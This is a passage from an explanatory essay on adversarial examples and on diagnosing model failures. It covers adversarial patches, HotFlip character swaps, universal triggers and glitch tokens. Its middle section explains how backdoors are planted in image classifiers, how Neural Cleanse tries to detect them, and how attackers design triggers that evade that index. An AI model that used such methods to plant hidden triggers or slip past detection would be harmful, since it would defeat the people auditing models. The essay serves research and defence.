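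The ranking also depended on the images. A conventional classifier pretrained on ImageNet matched people best on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but another model matched them better on the controversial images. Controversial images are therefore useful for choosing between models, but they can't expose a mistake that both models share. They also don't show how small a change to a photograph would make a model fail, because the search starts from noise. Someone studying one model could start from a test image instead, as Golan and colleagues did in a check on MNIST, and use a robust network as the second model.

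### Will more training remove the inhuman failures?

In a 2018 exchange reproduced in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about what adversarial examples imply for future AI. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing "weird squiggles" in the functions it learns, like those that adversarial examples expose. He predicted that when people were trying to build human-level AI, nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of computing power alone would remove them. He did not claim that robust learning is impossible in principle.

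Christiano thought that classifying all perturbed images correctly simply takes a bigger network than classifying most of them correctly. He guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

The direction of the trend up to 2024 supports Christiano's view. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from Mądry and colleagues' 46% in 2017 to 73.71%, partly through larger networks and more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* also shows that some of the remaining errors are on images that no longer fit their original label. In a small study, people gave that label to only about 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed the rest too much. The best network was therefore about 16 points behind people, although it was 26 points short of perfect accuracy.

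The same work estimates that closing that gap on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of tiny pictures, would take the methods of 2024 about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. That is some 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of that period's leading AI chips. Better methods would lower the figure, and an extrapolation that long could be badly wrong in either direction. But if it is roughly right, Christiano's guess may be true in principle while Yudkowsky is right about what computing power alone can do in practice.

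Success on this test would also settle only part of what the two were arguing about, because the test covers changes of up to 8 grey levels per value, while Christiano was talking about all perturbations of natural images. One commenter on the essay points out that for adversarial training, researchers must specify which changes an attacker may make and the correct answer after each one. They can assume that the label stays the same after a small change, but for larger changes they would have to ask people, which is slow. Gaziv and colleagues' results also suggest that people's own answers can shift after surprisingly small changes.

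Models may stop failing in ways people don't as they become more like people in other respects. Another commenter notes that ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer, classifies images by shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflict, compared with 96% for people. Someone replied that researchers had been trying to increase reliance on shape, so scale may not be the only cause.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on 118 ImageNet models. They compared each model's scores on 106 benchmarks with its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of a quarter, a half and one grey level. Some benchmarks measure how closely a model's activations match recordings from primate brains, and others measure how closely its answers match people's. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy.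 Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7% at the smallest budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at the other two. Many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robust accuracy at the larger budgets.

A few benchmarks did predict robustness well. Some compare a model's activations with the responses of early visual areas to textures, and others measure whether a model relies on shape when shape and texture conflict. (The paper's conclusion says these benchmarks measure a preference for texture over shape, but the conflict tests measure the reverse.) With 106 benchmarks, a few strong correlations could arise by chance, but Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison also linked greater reliance on shape to perturbations that people found more convincing. Reliance on shape may be a more promising target than general similarity to people.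 However, a correlation across already trained models can't show that teaching a network to use shape would make it robust, since adversarial training could produce both the reliance on shape and the robustness.

Even the most robust networks seem to fall short of human vision, since Salvatore and colleagues could generate recognisable animals from them for only a few classes.

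## Turning a failing input into a tested diagnosis

Suppose a model calls an altered photograph a fly, though people agree it still shows a bee. Nobody yet knows which other photographs the model will get wrong for the same reason, or what to change in its training data. A counterfactual explanation only has to account for this one decision, but a diagnosis also has to predict failures on inputs that the search did not produce.

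One failing input can't show that a model has a general fault. An attack searches for failures, so finding one is no evidence that they are common. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres dataset, errors were extremely rare but close to typical points. The perturbation may also work only because of a quirk of one training run, as Nakkiran's perturbations did. Even when people can recognize something in the perturbation, it changes thousands of pixel values at once, and the recognizable part may not be what changes the model's answer.

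A diagnosis therefore needs several steps:

1. Search for failures from many different inputs.
2. Look for something that the failures share.
3. State it as a hypothesis about the model, such as "a bee next to coloured discs is read as a fly".
4. Predict failures on natural inputs that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
5. Compare them with control inputs, altered just as much, on which the hypothesis predicts no failure.
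6. Repair the model, for example by training it on correctly labelled examples of the failure.
7. Search again, in case the repair only moved the fault or made it harder to find.

People are most likely to skip the control. Suppose a model calls 3% of new bee photographs flies, and the figure rises to 40% when someone pastes a traffic light into each. The control is to paste in a different object of the same size, such as a toaster. If the toaster gives 35%, covering part of a bee picture confuses the model, and traffic lights have little to do with it. If it gives 5%, traffic lights probably do matter. Someone who tries ten objects and reports the best will often find one that seems to work, so the final test needs photographs that weren't used to choose the object.

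### The bee and the traffic light

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, carried out most of these steps on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Pixel perturbations usually look like noise, so it is hard to form a hypothesis from them. They therefore searched for adversarial images by changing activations in the inner layers of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of objects. A small change there can alter a shape or a colour in the picture.

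In their most successful version, the generator produces a square patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph. The search solves

minimise over δ: E[ L(θ, A(x, δ), t) + λ · TV ]

Here δ is the change to the generator's activations, A(x, δ) is the photograph x with the resulting patch pasted in, and t is the target class. TV, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine speckle. E averages over many photographs, random patch positions, and random changes such as blurring and rotation. A patch that depends on a detail of one photograph does badly on the others, so the search itself finds failures across many inputs.

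In the bee example, all the photographs showed bees and the target was "fly". The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. But the patches might have worked through some other pattern that people did not notice. To check, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The traffic light has coloured circles but did not come from the generator. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the traffic light was added, and "fly" a probability of 97% afterwards.

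They ran similar tests on other pairs of classes. The patches that made the network classify Indian elephants as African ones suggested that a blue object would do the same, and it did in some photographs. They also tried generating the images that most strongly activate each class on its own, as a simpler way to get ideas. Those images gave no hint about blue objects and little about traffic lights. This is probably because the two elephant species share most of their features, so an image of what the network associates with one species doesn't show what would make it switch from the other.

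The 97% figure makes the test look more conclusive than it is. For each pair of classes, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the target's probability rose most. This proves that such failures exist, but it doesn't show how often a traffic light has this effect. The test also lacks a comparison with an unrelated object of the same size in the same 50 photographs. As a useful baseline, they pasted small pictures of the target class itself into random photographs. The target's average probability was only 0.24%, so an ordinary patch of this size has little effect on a random photograph. But a bee already resembles a fly, so a photograph of a bee may be easier to turn into a "fly" classification. Casper and colleagues describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

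Two further experiments tested how general such faults are and whether training can repair them. Casper and colleagues printed the best ten of 100 patches made to work on any photograph, and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The network gave the target class an average probability of 31%, so the patches kept much of their effect under real lighting and from real angles. They also trained the network on generated attacks for five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers. Half the images in each class contained an attack, so the network could not use the presence of a patch as a clue. Accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 42 percentage points, and by 60 for patches. They do not report searching for new attacks on the repaired networks, so the gain could be specific to the kind of patch used in training.

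### Success rates for natural patches

Guessing which real objects a patch resembles takes time, and the answer depends on who is looking. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates that step with a method called SNAFUE. The method first makes ten artificial patches for a pair of classes, a source and a target. It compares the network's activations for these patches with its activations for 265,457 natural images, using the layer before the logits. It then takes the 300 natural images most similar to any of the patches, leaving out those for which the network already ranks the target among its ten most likely classes. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

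SNAFUE found working patches for all nine pasted-image attacks that the researchers knew of from earlier work on ImageNet. They then ran it on every ImageNet class paired with each of the five classes that the network most often confuses with it, which gave 50,000 natural patches. Of these, 6.9% made the network classify at least half of the photographs as the target class, after subtracting those it already misclassified that way. As a control, they pasted in pieces cut from real pictures of the target class, screened them just as strictly, and found that 10.4% succeeded. So a natural image that does not look like the target to the network can be about two-thirds as likely to succeed as a piece of the target itself.

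The 6.9% may be somewhat too high because the success rates were probably measured on the same photographs used to select the patches. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and the screening used 50 of them. Testing the patches on new photographs would give a fairer figure, and screening random objects in the same way would show how much the screening alone contributes.

The rates were much lower for unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network classify ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine or a street sign. The artificial patches usually worked on more than half the photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. This calls for caution in step 2 of the procedure, because a generated patch can reliably cause an error even when the real objects it resembles do not. In that case, a description of the patch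 in ordinary words has left out whatever makes it work.

Natural patches that do fool the network can suggest different repairs. Patches of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles, and patches of cats made it classify envelopes as cartons. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs, which more varied photographs might fix. They attribute other errors, such as classifying a picture as a killer whale after a patch of black and white birds is added, to the network representing different things in the same way. For those, the training set may need examples that force the network to distinguish between these things.

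### Faults planted on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the full list of faults, so a convincing diagnosis may be wrong and a search that finds nothing may have missed something. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting faults. They trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 further on data in which a small share of the images had a chosen trigger and a wrong label. Researchers call such a fault a backdoor or trojan. There were 12, of three kinds:

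| Kind of trigger | Example | Share of images with the trigger that the network assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | A smiley face makes any picture a bullfrog | 92–98% |
| A visual style | Elephant-skin texture makes any picture ice cream | 82–100% |
| A natural object | A fork makes any picture a cicada | 31–43% |

The natural objects are the most realistic kind, but their rates are low. Although the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, it will usually give a different answer for a single photograph of a fork. One counterexample therefore isn't enough to refute a hypothesis about a model, just as one failure isn't enough to prove it, so the test has to compare rates.

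Casper and colleagues then gave nine tools the target class and had each generate images that might reveal the trigger. For each tool, a hundred people looked at its ten best images for each fault and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools were SNAFUE, two methods that search through an image generator, and one that visualises the output for the target class. Even with these, people picked the right trigger no more than half the time on average, and no tool worked for the visual styles. People did best when they saw the images from all nine tools together, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

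They also tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the answer. This task was much easier because the images already contained the trigger and the tools only had to highlight it. Most still struggled to do better than a program that marks edges.

The results probably overstate how well the tools would work on a real fault, because people debugging a model do not have a list of eight candidates or know which class to suspect. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, which makes them easier to find. The sample is also small, with 12 faults in one network, and Casper and colleagues developed two of the best tools themselves. The benchmark is more useful for identifying weak tools than for confirming that a tool is good.

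### Looking for a trigger that somebody hid

An attacker who plants a backdoor does not disclose the trigger or the target class. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for both by running a minimal-perturbation search for every class. Where the earlier searches changed one image, this one looks for a single change that works on all of them. It uses a pattern p and a mask m, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the pattern replaces each pixel:

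x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

For each class t, gradient descent adjusts m and p over many clean images to minimise

L(θ, x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term pushes every image towards class t, and the second keeps the mask small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the result as the smallest "shortcut" from all other classes to t. In a clean model, every class should need a fairly large mask, because the change has to outweigh whatever each image shows. If someone has trained the model to assign any image with a yellow sticker to class 5, a sticker-sized mask is enough for that class.

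To decide whether one mask is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse compares it with the others. The anomaly index is

(median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the sizes. If five classes need masks of size 40, 44, 46, 50 and 12, the median is 44. The distances from it are 4, 0, 2, 6 and 32, so the MAD is 4 and the index is 32/5.93, or about 5.4. Neural Cleanse treats anything above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

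A clean model can exceed that threshold by chance, because the index is calculated from the smallest mask. If the mask sizes of clean classes are independent and normally distributed, 1.4826 times the MAD is about one standard deviation, so a single class will seldom fall two standard deviations below the median. With ten clean classes, though, at least one will be that far below about 20% of the time, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. *BELT* (2023), a paper on evading such defences, therefore misreads the statistics when it gives the usual reading of the threshold, that a model above it is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. That probability also depends on how common backdoors are.

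A class may also be flagged when it has no planted trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a "trigger" recovered for the clean CIFAR-10 class "airplane". It succeeded almost every time, but it looked like an aeroplane, so the search had found a legitimate way to turn pictures into aeroplanes. The paper also reports that the search can stall in local minima and miss the pasted patches it was designed to find. Its alternative score compares the recovered trigger's effect before and after someone repairs the model. A planted trigger should stop working once the model has unlearned it, but a trigger that looks like an aeroplane should still be classified as "airplane".

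*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes the repair that goes with Neural Cleanse. The defender stamps the recovered trigger onto clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model further. (The paper states the threshold backwards, as if an index below 2 were the warning sign.)

Attackers have since designed backdoors that the index misses. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a clean CIFAR-10 model scored 1.32, while two models with hidden triggers scored 0.81 and 1.65. All three passed because they scored below 2, and the clean model scored higher than one of the backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse did flag a Tiny-ImageNet model but failed to recover the true triggers. *BadEncoder* (2021) put a backdoor in a pretrained network, and every classifier built on that network scored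 below 2. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse flagged no class, although triggers were present.

Such attacks are possible because the index assumes that the trigger is small and that few classes have one. A faint pattern over the whole image needs a large mask, and if an attacker plants triggers for many classes, the median mask size falls and none of them stands out. TABOR, a successor that puts further limits on the recovered pattern, was among the worst tools in the benchmark of planted faults, although it had worked on triggers of a few pixels.

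Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a routine check. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) ran it with a mask penalty of 0.02, a small extra penalty for ragged masks, and at most 300 steps per class, stopping early once the average probability of the target reached 99%. Early stopping saves time, but it can end the search before the mask has finished shrinking. The method compares minimal mask sizes, so an oversized mask could hide the difference it is meant to detect. A low anomaly index is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, just as the failure of a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness.

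### Swapping characters

Text poses a problem that images do not, because there is no character a hundredth of the way from "d" to "P". Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient anyway. A network that reads characters receives each one as a list of zeros with a single 1, which marks its place in the alphabet. The loss has a slope for every entry in that list, including the zeros. Replacing character a with character b turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

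∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

If the slope of the loss is 0.2 for "d" and 1.7 for "P", replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 1.5. One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible swap at every position. The estimate is rougher than for pixels because it applies the slope to a whole character swap instead of a tiny step. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps several promising sequences of swaps as candidates. The size of the perturbation is the number of swaps.

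Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that sorted news articles into four subjects. In a story about the anniversary of a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the network misclassify more than 90% of articles with at least 90% confidence. People's median accuracy at sorting the articles fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%, so the altered articles nearly always kept their meaning.

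To find what the failures had in common, Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at how the network represented the altered words. After "local" became "loral", its closest neighbours were "moral" and "coral". After "past" became "pas!t", they were "pasturing" and "pasture". A person sees a misspelling of the original word, but this network often represents it as a different word. (They chose words whose representation had moved a long way, so the examples illustrate the fault without measuring how common it is.)

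Testing a diagnosis also involves repairing the model and attacking it again. Training on HotFlip's character swaps lowered the error on ordinary articles from 8.27% to 7.65% and cut the success rate of a new attack from 98.2% to 69.3%. Training on random character changes cut the success rate only to 95.6%, so most of the gain in robustness came from using the gradient to choose the swaps. The success rate remained high partly because the attack used in testing was stronger than the quick version used in training.

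Word swaps are harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes the true class. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar meanings and the same part of speech. One or two swaps caused failures in 41 film reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

### One word that changes thousands of answers

A failure on a single sentence could depend on anything in it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for words that cause the same error in front of any input, which moves the search straight to what the failures share. They start with a filler such as "the" and use HotFlip's estimate to replace it. A model that reads words turns each into a list of numbers, called its embedding. If e is the current word's embedding, they choose the word whose embedding e′ minimises

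(e′ − e)·∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the target class's loss, averaged over a batch of inputs. They repeat this until the trigger stops improving.

One target was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. Another model labelled 99.4% of these altered pairs as contradictions.

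Wallace and colleagues suspected annotation artefacts, accidental regularities in how people had written the sentences. (These are flaws in a dataset, a narrower sense of the word than the artefacts of an instrument.) If the writers of contradictions often reached for "nobody", a model can predict the label from that word without comparing the sentences. To measure this, they used pointwise mutual information:

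PMI = log[ P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts. If a word is three times as common among contradictions as in the whole collection, its value for that label is log 3. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradictions, and the other triggers also ranked high for their target labels.

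That is a correlation, but it implies that other words with high values should work as triggers too, which can be tested without a gradient. Wallace and colleagues tried "no", "tv" and "naked" on entailment pairs, and accuracy fell to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8% respectively. The result for "tv" is the most convincing because the word doesn't deny anything. A "no" or "nobody" at the start of a sentence might reasonably be read as denying it, which would make "contradiction" a correct answer.

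*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) compared optimised triggers with random words on SNLI. For one pair of labels, the optimised word "mars" lowered accuracy from 91% to 0.1%, and the random word "sisters" lowered it to 0.6%. For another pair, "mars" lowered accuracy to 1.4%, and the random word "rats" lowered it to 10.4%. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) makes the same kind of comparison across the three classes. If almost any extra word sharply lowers the model's accuracy, the drop alone isn't evidence of an association with particular words.

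Wallace and colleagues suspect a second fault that could also explain this, which is that models lean towards entailment when the two sentences share many words. Any word that appears in only one sentence reduces the overlap, whether or not it is typical of contradictions. Less overlap should push the model away from entailment in general, while an artefact word should push it towards the label associated with that word. The 99.4% that became contradictions are therefore better evidence for the artefact hypothesis than the near-zero accuracy is. To separate the two hypotheses properly, researchers could insert rare words that aren't associated with any label and record which wrong answer the model gives.

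The same search led to a different diagnosis for SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions by picking out words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues fixed a false answer, such as "new york", and searched for words to put around it at the start of every paragraph. The model then answered "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. With "los angeles" in its place and the same surrounding words, the figure was 49.2%, so the fault had little to do with New York. Words that often appear next to true answers explained only part of the effect. Of 20 triggers built from such words for each type of question, the best fooled the model only slightly more often than the false answer alone.

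They next tested whether the model mainly looks for a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where". When they cut every question down to its first word, the trigger succeeded on all the "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the "why" questions. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a weak test because the shortened question gives the model no other information to use. A trigger with a different city swapped in succeeded on nearly half of the full questions, which is better evidence.

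### Tokens without training

Researchers sometimes find a fault while investigating something else. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were using gradient descent to find prompts that make GPT language models produce a chosen word. These models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own embedding. The search adjusts the prompt's embeddings while keeping them close to those of real tokens. To check whether tokens with related meanings lie close together, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each. The same strange strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". The discovery came from this side investigation, although it is often credited to the prompt search.

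When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". A few odd replies could have been chance, so they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It repeated the vast majority correctly. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 tokens still failed. About 241 of these were fragments that the model completed into familiar words, such as "ysics" into "physics". The other 133 or so produced evasions, insults or unrelated words. Separating the two groups mattered because the fragments fail for an ordinary reason and would have made the cause of the other failures harder to find.

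Readers who commented on the post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the strings to the usernames of people who had posted huge numbers of comments on a Reddit forum devoted to counting. Their explanation is that the usernames appeared so often in the text used to build the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, that they became tokens themselves. The model was then trained on different text, which contained hardly any of those comments, so it never learned what the tokens meant.

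If this account is right, other models should have such tokens wherever the two datasets differ, including strings unrelated to Reddit. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports that researchers had observed them across a variety of models, and presents a way to detect undertrained tokens automatically. Researchers can therefore look for the cause instead of waiting for someone to notice an odd reply. According to a later review in the comments, developers had mostly or entirely removed the fault from newer versions of the affected models.

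### When the model reveals only its answers

Most people who use the leading AI models in 2026 have no access to their gradients. Label-only attacks can estimate the gradient's direction from the model's answers alone, but they need an input that can change by tiny amounts. A written question can't, so these users have to vary it by hand and see which changes affect the answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a test of that kind. It has 544 prompts, some with images, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The tasks are easy for people. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

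As in step 1, the researchers first collected failures. They took elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media, added questions from public lists of failures and school-level exams, and grouped a pilot set of 500 under 23 narrow abilities. They then wrote new seed questions that each target a single ability, so that a wrong answer points to one weakness. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they built each family of four from one such seed.

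The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and a family of related versions of each task, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve at least one version in every family, so they didn't fail simply because they lacked the ability. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between sometimes succeeding and always succeeding was 80 percentage points.

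Part of the fall would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. For a diagnosis, it is more useful to know whether the errors cluster. Scattered errors suggest general unreliability, and many of them could be removed by asking several times and taking the most common answer. If the errors recur on one version of a task, they suggest a specific fault, and comparing that version with the others helps locate it. For example, if a model miscounts mugs only when two of them overlap, the next step is to make new pictures with and without overlapping mugs and compare the error rates.

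The errors clustered by type. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less on visual perception than on text and symbols. This suggests that many of these errors arise when the model processes the picture, before any reasoning.

Kelly and colleagues built every family from a seed that had already caused an error, so the percentages do not estimate how often these models fail at simple tasks in everyday use. The five models used to screen the seeds, which include Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, may also be at a disadvantage compared with other models, because every seed had caused an error in at least one of the five.
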